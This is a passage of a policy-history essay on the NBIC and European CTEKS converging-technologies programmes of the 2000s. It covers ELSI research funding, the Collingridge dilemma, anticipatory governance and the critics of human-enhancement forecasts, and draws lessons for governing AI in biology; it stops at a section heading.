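# What the converging technologies programmes of the 2000s teach about governing AI in biology and automated science

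## Converging technologies and the idea of governing in advance

Converging technologies are fields of research that enable one another, so that together they do what none could do alone. In the early 2000s the phrase usually meant nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The American programme for merging these fields called them NBIC, for nano-bio-info-cogno. A European expert group replied with its own approach, Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society, or CTEKS. Both came with a promise that governments would study and address the social consequences while the research was young, an idea still fairly new in science policy. Governments face a similar choice today over AI models that design proteins and laboratories in which software picks the experiments, and enough time has passed since the earlier programmes to check what became of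 that promise.

### The four fields

Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules; a nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Biotechnology uses living cells, or parts of them such as genes and enzymes, for practical purposes, such as making insulin with bacteria. Information technology stores, moves and processes data. Cognitive science studies how minds and brains perceive, remember and decide, drawing on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics and computing.

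In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist David Guston (2010) described a table-top device, then under development, that needs three of the four fields. It was designed to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for biomarkers, the molecules that can reveal a disease before symptoms appear. Tiny channels handle the fluid, biology supplies the list of molecules to look for, and software turns the readings into a diagnosis. The device does not use cognitive science, but a prosthetic arm that its wearer moves by thought would need all four fields.

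### Why governments wanted to act early

The European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s was the most recent bad memory. Britain had prepared for these crops with a 1990 law that created an advisory committee to judge, before any release, whether a given crop would harm health or the environment. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who had helped run this system. The committee's former chair said that a single insect-resistant oilseed rape was easy to approve because it would cover a small share of the country's farmland, so the loss of insects, and of food for birds, would be small. The chair said the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops, but knew of no mechanism for adding the effects together.

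Many of the public's objections had little to do with safety. People suspected that ministers and companies had already made the decision. They feared losing the choice of what to eat, thought the crops unnatural, and disliked the prospect of a few corporations controlling the food supply. A committee responsible only for safety could not consider these objections, so people ended up expressing them as arguments about safety.

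Nanotechnology looked like the next candidate for a backlash like the one against genetically modified (GM) foods. In 2003 the campaigning organisation ETC Group called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. Michael Honda, a California congressman who co-sponsored the House nanotechnology bill, wrote that policymakers had a chance to address unintended consequences before they occurred, "unlike what happened with genetically modified foods". Pincock's *Avoiding a nanotech backlash* reported that the British think tank Demos warned the following year that companies had not learned the lesson of GM and needed public debate at an earlier stage of research. The worry persisted in 2008, when David Rejeski, director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told a Senate subcommittee that consumers might one day choose products with a "No-Nano" label.

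These people drew different lessons. Rejeski worried about the consequences of losing public confidence. Kearnes and colleagues thought the problem was deeper, in a system that never let outsiders question what the research was for. Honest communication and good safety testing would be enough for a government that accepts Rejeski's view, but one that agrees with Kearnes and colleagues has to give the public some influence over which research goes ahead, which few science agencies have wanted to do.

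Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised a larger fear in an essay for the magazine *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that older weapons lacked. A bomb explodes only once, but the organisms and machines these technologies produce could copy themselves and multiply out of control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while Joy thought the newer technologies might require knowledge alone, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. On nanotechnology, Joy drew on Eric Drexler, who had imagined "assemblers" that build things molecule by molecule. Drexler had also warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, which enthusiasts called the "grey goo" problem.

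Joy judged the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible "quite likely within the next 20 years", but 20 years later nobody had built one. The point about knowledge and small groups does not depend on assemblers, though, and the essay had a political effect whatever its merits as a forecast. The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of a hearing held that April, opens with a briefing paper that cites both Joy and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a swarm of murderous nanoscale robots. According to the briefing, many experts had dismissed Joy's scenario as science fiction, but the essay had set off a debate. The briefing also listed a more ordinary hazard among the most salient concerns: nanoparticles are small enough to enter living tissue, and some might be toxic.

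Governments also had a model to copy. In October 1988 James Watson, the first director of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the project's budget would pay for the study of its effects on society. This became ELSI research, or research on ethical, legal and social implications, funded by the science programme it studies. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the project in the US, said the aim was to find problems and work out solutions before new genetic knowledge entered health care. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the institute first set aside 3 per cent of its budget for ELSI, that the share reached 5 per cent in 1991, and that Congress wrote "not less than 5 percent" into law in 1993.

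Watson's motives were mixed. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes his later remark that "It kept us from being attacked". Critics have objected from the start that scholars funded by a project will hesitate to question it. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the 2008 American law against genetic discrimination and to the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics over gene patents. Their claim calls for some caution, because the programme funds Dolan's research centre and it is hard to tell how much the research contributed to either outcome.

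Nanotechnology's supporters noticed the precedent. In AIP's magazine *Physics Today*, Vicki Colvin, who directed a Rice University centre on nanomaterials in the body and the environment, cited the genome project as a good example and the nuclear and GM industries as bad ones. Meanwhile, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, had invited work on societal implications in its nanotechnology calls for fiscal year 2001 without reserving a share of the funding for it. The agency received few proposals and funded none. A National Academy of Sciences review, which the House Committee on Science quoted at length, blamed the design of the calls. Social scientists had to compete directly against physicists and engineers, societal study was one of six optional extras in a proposal, and no social scientist sat on the review committees.

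### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early is also difficult, as the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote the original passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow". Control is hard at this later stage mostly because of power. Firms, workers and customers arrange their affairs around the technology, and the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that these groups then have an interest in keeping it and obstruct control. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the car's effects on cities, and by the time anybody could, millions of people lived in suburbs where they could not manage without a car.

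Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, rather than to improve forecasting. That meant choosing many small units over a few huge ones, keeping fixed costs low and keeping several options open at once. Collingridge listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to reverse, and applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. A society that stays flexible does, however, give up some economies of scale. Responsible research and innovation is the European and British policy of building anticipation, reflection and public involvement into funded research. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on this policy constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. In particular,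 these writers pass over Collingridge's suspicion of experts who serve the organisations that commission them.

### Anticipatory governance

Guston's answer to the dilemma goes by the name of anticipatory governance. Guston defines it as a capacity, spread broadly through society and able to act on many kinds of input, to manage emerging knowledge-based technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts:

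- Foresight means working out several plausible futures for a technology so that people can argue about them.
- Engagement means a two-way exchange between researchers and the public about values and goals, early enough to matter.
- Integration means that social scientists and humanists work alongside natural scientists and engineers during the research itself.

Guston thinks the three fail if different groups do them separately. A citizens' panel needs scenarios to discuss, for example, and the social scientist in the laboratory needs to know what the citizens thought. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which Guston directed, tried to do all three in one organisation.

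Anticipation in this sense is different from prediction. Guston traces the word to Latin roots meaning to take something into possession beforehand, and ties it more to "capacity" than to "foresee". A town can train a fire brigade, for example, without predicting a fire. Guston therefore asks whether a scenario is plausible rather than which of several is most likely.

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann is doubtful about anticipatory governance, which he describes as preparedness based on knowledge of what may come. Guston would reject that description, but Nordmann has a point about practice. The accuracy of the scenarios hardly matters if a workshop leaves people quicker to respond to whatever happens, but it matters a great deal if they design safeguards for the particular futures they discussed.

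Anticipatory governance differs from ordinary regulation in more than timing, since regulation can also come early. Britain's rules for GM crops were in place before there were any products to regulate, and officials regarded them as precautionary for that reason. Those rules went wrong because they allowed only questions about the physical risk of one crop at a time. Anticipatory governance allows questions about purpose and ownership, and it treats the laboratory as a place where governing happens. Guston also places it between two crude positions, "doing" (let the technology come and let people adapt) and "banning". Between these are licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, testing regimes, standards and codes of conduct, as well as public education and protest, so ordinary regulation is one of the tools of anticipatory governance.

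Unlike a regulator, anticipatory governance cannot compel anyone to act. It therefore addresses the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, ignorance, more than the second, entrenched interests. Guston more or less concedes this. The Arizona centre had shown in 2008 that a national citizens' forum on nanotechnology could work, but two years later Guston was still asking who would run one to influence policy directly, and which incentives and political coalitions would make institutions change.

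### The cases in order of date

- 2000: President Clinton launches the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the umbrella for federal research in the field.
- 2001–2002: American scientists and officials hold workshops on NBIC and publish the founding American report.
- 2003: Congress passes, and President George W. Bush signs, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act.
- 2004: The European expert group publishes its CTEKS report.
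- 2005: The Arizona State centre opens in October with NSF money, according to nanoHUB's *Toward Anticipatory Governance*. It held its final event in May 2016, which its museum partner, the NISE Network, attended.
- 2008: The European Commission recommends a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. Its successor policy, responsible research and innovation, runs through the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme from 2014 to 2020.
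- 2020: Explicit requirements for nanomaterials take effect under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, after a decade and more of argument over safety rules on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Four senses of survival

Whether any of these mechanisms lasted depends on what counts as lasting. A mechanism survives in law if the statute, rule or recommendation behind it still stands, in funding if somebody still pays for it, and in practice if people still do the work. It survives as an idea if people elsewhere have taken it up, perhaps under a different name.

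Suppose a parliament passes a law in 2005 that requires its research ministry to bring together twenty citizens every year to question scientists about brain implants. The treasury cuts the funding in 2011 and the ministry stops holding the panel in 2012, but the law remains in force. A city abroad, whose officials once sat in on a session and liked it, now runs panels of the same design on self-driving cars. The original panel survives in law and as an idea, but it has no money and no longer meets. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether one reads only the statute book or asks for the minutes of last year's meeting.

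The ELSI programme has an uneven record, but its funding has grown substantially. Dolan and colleagues put its budget at $1.57 million in 1990, and NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives $23.53 million for fiscal year 2023. It probably helped that the law sets the programme's share as a percentage of the institute's budget, so its funding rises with that budget and nobody has to justify the share again each year. The idea also spread abroad. *Adapt or perish?* recounts that the European Union began funding ELSA research (the A is for "aspects") in 1994, partly on the American model. Canada and South Korea also set up their own programmes.

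The programme still funds research, and NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) counts more than 600 funded projects over 35 years. Its early role in policy ended much sooner. At first a working group of outside experts ran task forces on privacy and insurance and proposed policy options. In 1996 its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what Andrews regarded as interference by the institute's director, Francis Collins. An outside evaluation recommended a new structure, the remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group's work had ended. The advisory groups that followed have mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence, and note that other federal committees took over some of its policy work. The Department of Energy, the project's other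 American sponsor, eventually closed its own smaller ELSI programme.

In May 2026 NHGRI's advisory council considered *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), a plan to renew the funding call with only minor changes. But the NHGRI working group reported to the same meeting that the institute had lost its communications staff and could not update its website. The group thought it imperative to tell researchers that ELSI funding was still available.

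## The American workshops and report of 2001 and 2002

The American programme grew out of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and Mihail Roco, an engineer at NSF, was the leading figure in both. He proposed the initiative at the White House in March 1999 (Roco, 2023, *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*) and then chaired the committee that coordinated it across federal agencies. He worked on convergence with William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist known for studies of new religious movements, who was deputy director of the NSF division for information and intelligent systems. They held a planning meeting in May 2001 and a workshop on 3 and 4 December at NSF in Virginia, with the Department of Commerce as co-sponsor.

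Speakers gave about 50 presentations. The speakers included former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, an undersecretary of commerce, senior managers from IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and scientists from federal agencies and national laboratories. Roco and Bainbridge edited the results into *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report of about 400 pages published in June 2002. The Ecologist's *Future Perfect?* put the number of contributors at 80, from industry, universities and government.

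The book is an anthology. Its editors, Roco and Bainbridge, wrote an overview and a set of recommendations, and the other contributors wrote signed statements on subjects from farming to uploading human consciousness into computers. The editors made no serious attempt to rank these ideas or judge which were realistic. A claim that critics attribute to "the report" therefore often belongs to one contributor.

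### From the nanoscale to human abilities

The overview begins with the structure of matter and goes on to make a promise about people. At sizes between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, atoms form the complex molecules that make up both living cells and manufactured devices. *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006), the third volume of the series, gives examples of things at this scale. Transistors on chips at the time were as little as 50 nanometres wide. The sacs in which nerve cells store their chemical signals and the gaps those signals cross are of similar size.

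Roco and Bainbridge inferred that tools made for one field would work in the others. A microscope that images the surface of a chip can also image a protein. They expected mathematics and computing to connect one level of nature to the next, from molecules to cells, brains and whole societies. The separate sciences would become parts of a single science, an idea the biologist E. O. Wilson had popularized in a 1998 book. Engineers could then improve bodies and minds, because scientists would understand them in the same terms as machines. The editors expected large gains within 10 to 20 years.

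The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared scale to a shared science. Knowing the size of a nerve cell's chemical sacs helps an engineer build a probe, but it does not explain how a brain stores the memory of a face. Roco and Bainbridge emphasized the study of complex systems because they knew that something had to connect the levels, but the methods they needed did not yet exist. Two decades later, Roco wrote that researchers had still not fully reached the goal of general methods for designing materials from the nanoscale up, because reliable predictive tools were not ready. He credits AI and better layered models with significant progress in the last few years. If bottom-up prediction was this hard for materials, it was never likely to work for minds by 2022.

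### Themes, projects and forecasts

The editors sorted the contributions into six themes:

- what the merger of the four fields could achieve overall
- better thinking and communication
- better health and stronger bodies
- benefits for groups and for society as a whole
- defence and national security
- a single, unified science and how schools should teach it

They also listed twenty benefits that convergence could bring within two decades. Some were modest, such as wearable health sensors, but others included bodies that resist ageing and profitable use of the resources of the Moon and asteroids. The editors thought that if many of these areas advanced at once, the century could end in "world peace, universal prosperity" and a humanity that works like one interconnected brain.

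The Human Cognome Project was the most ambitious of the research proposals. Its backers wanted to chart the structure and functions of the human mind in an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. No government launched a project under that name, but the American BRAIN Initiative and the European Human Brain Project, both begun in 2013, took on parts of the task. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, and the following year another team mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, so the chart remains very far from complete. Wiring alone may also explain less than the project's backers assumed. Biologists mapped the wiring of all 302 nerve cells in a small worm in 1986, and decades later they were still arguing over how it produces the worm's behaviour.

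The Communicator was a proposed portable system to help groups work together. It would translate between languages, help people with disabilities take part, teach, and adjust its manner to each user. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence*, an early and scornful review, called it "mysterious". The Communicator now looks like the best forecast in the book. A smartphone with live translation, video calls and an AI assistant does most of what its designers described. But those products came from the consumer electronics and software industries, with no obvious contribution from a merger with biology or cognitive science. The designers also expected that people who could communicate easily would cooperate better, and the record of social media gives little support to that expectation.

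By 2002 there was some evidence that brain-machine interfaces, which carry signals directly between a brain and a device, could work. Miguel Nicolelis, a contributor to the book, and his colleagues had recently shown that signals from a monkey's brain could move a robot arm. Another contributor, Rodolfo Llinás, suggested reaching the brain with fine wires threaded through its blood vessels. The company Synchron first placed electrodes in a patient through the jugular vein in 2019. In January 2024 Neuralink implanted its device in a paralysed man, who then used it to move a cursor. In 2023 two research teams turned the attempted speech of paralysed patients into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation.

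The overview had promised fast interfaces that would transform factory work, control cars and create new sports, but implants still go mainly to people with paralysis or other serious conditions. The ethicist Bert Gordijn identified one reason in his 2006 critique, *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. A direct link between two brains would require scientists to understand how a brain forms thoughts. Without that knowledge, a message would have to come in through the senses, perhaps as text scrolling before the eyes. The speech implants of 2023 fit this analysis, since they decode the brain's commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat.

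In general, the forecasts that needed only better electronics and software did well, and those that required scientists to understand or alter the body did badly. Roco and Bainbridge expected robots and software agents to become far more useful because they would work on "principles compatible with human goals". They assumed this compatibility would come with the technology. Software agents have become far more useful, but getting them to pursue the goals their users intend is still an unsolved research problem.

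### How the report handled risk

Roco and Bainbridge addressed social consequences more fully than most research programmes of the time. They wrote that ethical, legal, economic and environmental questions should be addressed from the beginning, and that social scientists and civic organisations should take part. They said that the government must fund research on societal implications, and that a government organisation must monitor "potential undesirable secondary effects" so that it could anticipate and correct problems.

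The recommendation lacked detail, though. The genome project reserved a fixed share of its budget for such research, but the NBIC report did not propose one. It also did not specify which organisation would do the monitoring or what powers that organisation would have. A monitor without powers could do little about the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, the resistance of entrenched interests.

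The words "secondary effects" also narrow the task. The goal is better human performance, and the monitors look for unwanted by-products, so nobody has the job of asking whether the goal is good. Britain's committee on GM crops had the same gap.

The editors seem to have thought that agreement on goals would come about on its own. One of their twenty forecasts was that control over the genes of people, animals and crops would greatly benefit human welfare, and that a widespread consensus on the ethical, legal and moral issues "will be built in the process".

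The history of human gene editing is a fair test of that prediction. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, prominent researchers called for a moratorium, and a Chinese court sent He to prison. A consensus of sorts did form, but it was against the experiment.

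### Critics and replies

Much of the early criticism was about tone. The New Atlantis reviewer compared the book to a 1950s magazine article on the wonders of the year 2000. In August 2002, CNET reported doubts about whether the "sci-fi promises" could come true and whether technology would save the world at all. ETC Group took the promises more seriously. It called the programme the "Little BANG", for bits, atoms, neurons and genes, and listed nine ideas it found particularly alarming, beginning with the Human Cognome Project. It thought that combining these technologies could extend control over matter, life and even "the collective mind".

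These complaints reflected a suspicion that the programme served transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Bainbridge's reply, in a 2007 essay for the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, more or less confirmed it. Bainbridge argued that Western ethics rests on religious beliefs that science is undermining. In Bainbridge's view, either competing fundamentalisms might halt science, or a unified science might provide "a dynamic new creed to replace religion" and allow people to transform their own nature. Bainbridge also criticised the precautionary stance of the European expert group, which had rejected the engineering of minds and bodies.

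Roco's defence was more conventional. In a chapter of the 2006 volume he edited with Bainbridge, he wrote that the work must respect immediate concerns such as privacy and the toxicity of new materials, and longer-term ones such as human integrity and dignity. The list is reasonable, but it leaves out what would count as a violation of human dignity, which was the point in dispute.

The philosopher Andy Clark offered a better argument for enhancement, also in 2007. A blind person who uses a cane for long enough stops noticing it and feels the pavement through it, because the brain has absorbed the tool into its sense of the body. Clark thought human minds had always been open to this kind of restructuring, so there is no sharp line between supporting a person with tools and altering the person. People should therefore choose their tools more carefully, because the choice affects who they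 become.

Clark's argument weakens the objection that brain implants are unnatural, but an implant, unlike a cane, can't simply be put down. In Collingridge's terms, it is a technology whose mistakes are hard to correct. When the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, more than 350 people had one, and some lost what sight it had given them when the device failed.

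Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, objected to the ambition of NBIC itself. He saw in it an old dream of escaping the human condition, in which people are made rather than born and no longer die. He also argued that as people gain the power to redesign nature, they lose control over what they release, a worry similar to the one Bill Joy had raised in *Wired*. Safety tests could not answer these objections. They required a public debate about ends, which the programme had no place for.

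The military content drew criticism too. National security was one of the six themes, and the editors expected lightweight "war fighter systems", uncrewed combat vehicles and defences against biological and chemical attack. This emphasis came partly from the timing of the workshop, which took place less than three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The armed forces also had money to spend on human enhancement and a clear use for soldiers who tire less. Canada's defence research agency soon took up the subject and considered a helmet with tunable hearing and night vision. The organisers do not seem to have answered this criticism directly, but they may have decided to stress other things, since none of the 19 chapter titles in the 2006 volume mentions defence.

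Gordijn assessed two claims by the programme's supporters, that it was new and that its prospects were extraordinarily good. The first is open to doubt, since plans to improve human beings are ancient and several popular books of the late 1990s had already predicted radical life extension and enhancement. Gordijn also pointed out that a 2001 report from the research institute RAND had described much the same combination of biology, nanotechnology and computing before the NSF workshop. The meaning of "convergence" also varied. Gordijn noticed that one contributor used it to mean nearly the opposite of reductionism, the attempt to explain things by their smallest parts, while the editors built their case on matter at the nanoscale.

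Bainbridge and Roco answered such doubts by granting that sciences had merged before, as in biochemistry and astrophysics, but they regarded those cases as small and local compared with a merger of all the major fields at once. They did not say how to tell such a merger from many small ones. Their volume does include a chapter by Evan Michelson on possible measures, such as government spending, university programmes, alliances between firms and patent citations.

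Roco reports that in 2022 about 41 per cent of NSF's active nanotechnology awards overlapped with the advanced bioeconomy, and 10 per cent with digital and AI systems, up from 5.3 per cent two years earlier. Only 6 per cent overlapped with research on cognition and the brain. Biology and nanotechnology had clearly converged by then, but there was still little overlap with the "cogno" in NBIC, on which most of the promises about human minds depended.

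### What followed

Three more NBIC conferences took place, in Los Angeles in 2003, New York in 2004 and Hawaii in 2005. The Los Angeles papers became *The Coevolution of Human Potential and Converging Technologies*, and the New York meeting led to *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*. A fourth book, *Progress in convergence* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006), still called converging technologies the chief area for innovation in the years ahead.

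Bainbridge and Roco wrote that the question at the first conference had been whether visionary work on NBIC would have any impact, and that at the later ones it was "how and when?" They presented this shift as a step towards using the technologies sooner and more responsibly, and the volume closes with four chapters on social, legal and ethical questions. Yet the shift came only a few years after the first workshop, when critics were still disputing whether the aim was desirable.

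The report's main recommendation was that the government make converging technologies for human performance a national research priority. They never became one in the way nanotechnology did. Congress passed a law for nanotechnology in 2003, and the next research initiative it wrote into law was for quantum technology, 15 years later by Roco's count. The monitoring body for NBIC was not set up either. Money for convergence came through existing programmes, and Roco notes that NSF's nanotechnology budget had paid for convergence awards since 2001.

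The report had more influence abroad, where people argued with it. In a study for the Council of Europe, the Dutch technology assessment body Rathenau Instituut named the 2001 workshop as one of the first events to prompt international interest in the social effects of emerging technologies. The European Commission (2004) published its expert group's reply within three years of the workshop. In Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's national research centre, set up a centre for the same four fields.

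A decade later, Roco, Bainbridge and colleagues (2013) extended the idea far beyond the original four fields in *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society*. NBIC became one of four "platforms", alongside human activities, the Earth's environment and society as a whole. AAAS's *Nanotechnology and Convergence*, the abstract of a 2014 conference talk, presents the wider vision as a ten-year one within the longer-term framework of 2002.

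The 2013 team said experience had confirmed that the four fields could be integrated, but conceded that this had happened mostly in a "reactive" way, as researchers responded to chances to collaborate. The original plan had called instead for a concentrated national effort. The team's new definition of convergence covered almost any productive interaction between disciplines and communities, so it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it.

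NSF adopted the broad version. It made convergence research one of its ten "Big Ideas" in 2016 and launched the Convergence Accelerator, a funding programme for teams from different fields, in 2019. NSF's *Convergence Accelerator* overview defines convergence as merging ideas, approaches and technologies from many sectors to solve problems too large for one discipline. The 2023 call covered water supply, chemical sensors and designs that borrow from biology (NSF 2023). Teams could win funding for work unrelated to improving human memory or connecting brains to machines.

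NSF planned to extend the programme to ten regions over three years, with at least two events in each, and its *TIP Timeline* records an expansion into the Southwest in December 2024. In 2026 the same directorate launched a different scheme, Tech Accelerators, which NSF says is meant to turn basic research into market-ready technology to benefit the economy and national security. It is unclear whether the new scheme replaces the older one or will run beside it.

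## The European expert group's answer of 2004

The European Commission set up its expert group, "Foresighting the New Technology Wave", in December 2003, a year and a half after the American NBIC report. Kristine Bruland, a historian at the University of Oslo, chaired the 25 members, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote the report as rapporteur. Most members were social scientists, philosophers, economists and futurists, but the group also included a neurobiologist, a nanochemist, a physicist and AI researchers. The group met four times and delivered its report in July 2004. The Commission wanted a European approach rather than a rebuttal of the American report, but it listed "realism" among the group's ten guiding principles and remarked that critics had repeatedly faulted the American report for its assumptions about how technology would develop.

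### Convergence needs a goal

Nordmann (2004), in *Converging Technologies*, defined the subject as technologies and bodies of knowledge that enable each other "in the pursuit of a common goal". The goal is essential to the argument because nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing are enabling technologies, which make many things possible without pointing towards any one of them. They converge where somebody has a use for the combination, and different goals require different sciences. The title of the American report includes such a goal, converging technologies *for* improving human performance. A Norwegian researcher gave the group the example of converging technologies for waters that produce salmon, which would combine salmon genomics, environmental science and economics.

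Whoever chooses the aim therefore decides much of what gets researched and who benefits. The group wanted governments to make that choice openly, with social scientists, companies and citizens' organisations taking part before anyone issued a call for proposals. It called this approach CTEKS. The group deliberately avoided naming a single European goal as an alternative to human performance.

The choice matters for products such as the prosthetic hand that researchers at Lund University in Sweden were developing, which its wearer would control through nerve or brain signals. A company that wants to sell many of these hands will find too few disabled customers, so it will turn to soldiers, gamers and people who want a better hand than their own. A public health service could instead provide the hand as a costly, individually fitted treatment with long training. The spending would then create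 work for therapists, and the hand would remain a medical device. There would be no need to ban enhancement, because people would have little reason to pursue it.

To find suitable goals, the group imagined four versions of Europe in 2020. The versions differed in how much public resistance mattered, whether governments protected cultural diversity, and whether growth took priority over social and environmental justice. Health, education, information networks, energy and the environment remained research priorities in all four, although the group expected more public argument about the last two.

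Technologies often combine without anyone setting a common aim, and the definition leaves these cases out. Phone makers added cameras, music players and satellite navigation because the parts became cheap and customers liked having them in one device. Nordmann mentions the merging of phones, cameras and computers, but as a separate sense of the word "convergence".

People may also use a technology for purposes other than the goal it was built for. One of the group's sample projects was natural language processing, which would help Europeans communicate across their many languages. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation. Within a few years engineers were using it for chatbots and for models of proteins. A public panel on the goal of better translation would have had little reason to discuss chatbots or proteins.

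The most practical limit is money, because a public body can choose goals only for research it pays for, and the report put the private share of EU research investment at 56 per cent. The group admitted that CTEKS offered no safeguard against harmful products from private companies or from countries outside Europe. The subject came up again at a European Parliament workshop in June 2006, which *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, 2006) describes. When participants discussed who was in the driver's seat, the philosopher Jean Paul Van Bendegem said that the problem was rather "who owns the fuel". Choosing the goal gives a government real influence where it is the main funder or customer, as with the artificial hand in a public health service, but only weak influence elsewhere.

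### Engineering "of" and "for" the mind and body

Some American contributors had proposed altering the brain itself, for example with implants that would improve memory. The European group called this engineering "of" the mind and preferred engineering "for" the mind, which meant tools and surroundings that help people to learn, communicate and make decisions. For the body, it likewise favoured quick diagnostic chips and health monitoring over electronic or physical modifications.

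The report makes part of the case with a short science fiction story in which brain implants that give access to expert knowledge go on sale after successful trials. Two years later it turns out that 5 per cent of them never work, and another 5 per cent of users lose access within three months. Half of the remaining users have to close their eyes and concentrate to retrieve anything, and a few people suffer brain damage. A voice-operated wristband already provides the same services, so the implants fail commercially. The wristband was a good guess, since phones and watches with voice assistants reached the shops long before any such implant for healthy people.

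A wristband also has the advantage over an implant that a person can take it off. But the distinction between "of" and "for" is less firm than it looks. The report concedes that both approaches make the mind a target of design, and that video games already affect how people think. It also imagines patients with simple depression talking to a "talking head", a program that listens and responds with unlimited patience. Such a program counts as engineering for the mind, but a lonely patient could come to depend on it heavily. The group accepted that people might surrender freedom and responsibility to machines under either approach.

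Berloznik and colleagues complained that the report "cleverly circumnavigates the thorny issue of improving humans". This seems fair. The report raises the questions of whether laws against doping in sport should extend to people who use chemical or electronic aids to compete for a job, and whether ordinary medical ethics covers somebody who wants an implant that stimulates pleasure. It doesn't answer either question. A preference for wristbands helps an agency decide what to fund, but it offers little help to a regulator once a company has a safe implant and willing customers.

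### Four traits and three kinds of risk

The group expected applications of converging technologies to share four traits, each with benefits and dangers:

- Embeddedness means that devices become small and numerous and disappear into the surroundings, like the electric grid. They could monitor pollution or health without anyone having to think about them, but people would also stop noticing how much they depended on them.
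- Unlimited reach is the expectation that anything made of molecules, or describable as information, is open to engineering. This encourages inventive solutions. It could also persuade governments that a technical fix for pollution is on its way and that nobody needs to consume less.
- Engineering of the mind and body, which here includes the "for" variety, could improve health and decisions. The danger is that people lose skills and responsibility as machines take over their choices, with autonomous weapons as the extreme case.
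- Specificity means that developers can fit an application to one patient's genome or one region's needs. It then becomes harder for outsiders to know where a device is present, whom it serves and who can switch it off.

The report's best illustration of embeddedness is the sealed, air-conditioned office. The executives who commission one do not explicitly decide that their staff may no longer open a window. That restriction follows from a separate economic decision, and the staff cannot easily opt out of it. The example is awkward for the group's main argument, though, because the problem comes from the means chosen, and an open debate about the goal could easily have missed it.

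The group then sorted risks by their origin. One kind comes from the benefits themselves, so it arises even when the technology works as intended. For example, greater efficiency can put people out of work, and treatments that only some can afford can widen the gap between rich and poor.

Another kind comes from misuse, or from development outside the CTEKS framework. The group's main worry here was military use. Particles that carry a medicine into the brain could carry an incapacitating agent instead, and a treatment that acts only when it detects a certain DNA pattern could become a weapon against people with that pattern, or even against one person. One civilian example was a Spanish nightclub that was already offering its members a rice-sized implanted chip to identify them and pay for their drinks, while ethicists were still discussing whether such implants were legitimate.

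Inherited risks are those that each contributing field brings with it, such as the toxicity of nanoparticles, the misuse of genetic screening or the loss of privacy through computing. The group identified these risks but set them aside, reasoning that they were not specific to converging technologies and that other expert bodies were already dealing with them.

That was sensible for a group with about seven months, but it left a gap. Some risks belong to no single field, because they arise when one technology removes the obstacle that had kept another fairly safe. Suppose a toxicologist finds a carrier particle harmless, and a drug regulator finds a compound harmless because it cannot get into the brain. Both are right until somebody uses the particle to carry the compound there. Sending inherited risks back to separate committees makes them more likely to miss such a combination. Britain's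 crop-by-crop approvals of GM plants had the same weakness.

The group recognised some such cases. Its two military examples depend on a combination of fields, and it pointed out that European law regulated devices such as syringes separately from medicines, although a particle that delivers a drug has features of both. It also warned that materials with truly novel properties might bring unknown dangers. But these examples appear under other headings in the report. The group never made risk from combining fields a separate category or gave anyone responsibility for looking for it, even though its report was about convergence.

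### Whether the fields were really converging

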